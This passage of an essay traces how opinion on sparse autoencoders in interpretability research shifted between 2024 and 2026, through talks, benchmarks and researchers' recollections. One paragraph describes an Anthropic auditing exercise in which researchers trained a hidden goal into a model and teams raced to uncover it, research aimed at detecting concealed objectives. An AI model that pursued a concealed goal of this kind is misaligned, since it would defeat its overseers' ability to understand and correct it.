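In December 2024, two talks at NeurIPS workshops addressed the doubts directly. In one, *The Current State of Interpretability and Ideas for Scaling Up*, Geiger (2024) argued that the SAE paradigm "fails to make good on the tools and theories from causality" that mechanistic understanding needs. He wanted methods that learn from what happens when researchers change a model's activations. His criticism may have been easier to discount because he had developed distributed alignment search, the competing method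 that beat SAEs in the test on cities.

In the other talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) promised to assess what the field had learned over the past year about how well SAEs work, what their biggest problems were, and where to go next. Nanda was the person most associated with promoting SAEs, and three months before the DeepMind post he was treating their value as an open question in front of a conference audience.

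By January 2025, people who doubted sparse autoencoders were also writing with people who built them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes Casper and Geiger among its authors, along with Nanda, Bloom and researchers from Anthropic.

### Whether the field was slow

The first published failures on practical tasks date from September and October 2024, about six months before the DeepMind post of March 2025. That isn't long for a research field, especially as the evidence in between was mixed. In October, Anthropic's biology classifier did slightly better with latents. Kantamneni and Engels first reported that SAE probes won more than a quarter of their comparisons, and only later found out why. Matryoshka SAEs, introduced in December, gave researchers good reason to think the worst known fault could be fixed. Much of the delay was the time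 needed to run proper tests, many of which SAE researchers ran.

Some people had also given up on SAEs earlier. Garriga-Alonso reports that Lee Sharkey's group did so because of its theory of how transformers represent concepts. The group published its method for decomposing weights in early 2025, so it must have started that work before the DeepMind post.

The hope for a complete account faded slowly. Anthropic said in May 2024 that finding a full set of features would be "cost-prohibitive" with the methods of the time. Ten months later, Marks still thought many people needed to revise their views substantially on this point. Anyone willing to accept the cost arithmetic could have seen the problem without a new experiment.

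Who gave the warning may also have mattered. Garriga-Alonso places the turning point at the DeepMind post, although AxBench, which came from outside the circle of SAE researchers, had reported worse numbers for SAEs two months earlier. Nanda says he wrote the post "slightly provocatively" to help the field shift. But the post could also cite AxBench, Kantamneni's team and Farrell's, so readers had their evidence to consider as well as its authors' reputation. The effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of the evidence, and the case for it is mostly two people's recollections.

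### Whether it then swung too far

Nanda also says people often misread him as thinking that SAEs are terrible and don't work. He thought they were a fairly useful tool that didn't deserve so much of the field's attention. Garriga-Alonso meets people who tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should do something else, and he calls this an overcorrection.

He argues that many latents are uninterpretable but a good portion aren't, and that researchers can already trace circuits through latents as long as they keep track of the error. He also thinks SAEs are the best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and that fully understanding such models depends on finding those concepts. For future work, he suggests using earlier tokens to decide which latents should fire, choosing latents by reinforcement learning, or looking for a better theory of how models represent concepts,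 though he has no results for these ideas. He admits that SAEs never helped in his own research, which was on small recurrent networks that he could analyse by hand.

Nanda's examples are stronger because they involve competition. In an exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and several teams tried to find it. A team with an SAE won, and its one member in New York finished before his colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. SAEs also did well at explaining which newspaper headlines people click on, a question for which an established field already had baselines and metrics. In both cases, the people searching didn't know in advance what they were looking for. Marks later found that searching the training data also works well, which somewhat weakens the first example but not the second.

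Jørgensen and Hansen attributed SAEs' fall in reputation for steering to their poor scores on AxBench. They showed that better labels make up much of the shortfall, though prompting still did better. The change in opinion seems to have affected what people said about SAEs more than what they worked on. There's little sign that research stopped. DeepMind released a second, larger Gemma Scope nine months after its post, and new training methods and benchmarks kept appearing through 2026.

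Some people defend SAEs by saying they will match probes in a year and overtake them the year after. Nanda says this is close to unfalsifiable. He thinks a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now. But he also says that people who wanted SAEs only for discovery should be much happier with how things went than people who expected them to help with everything.
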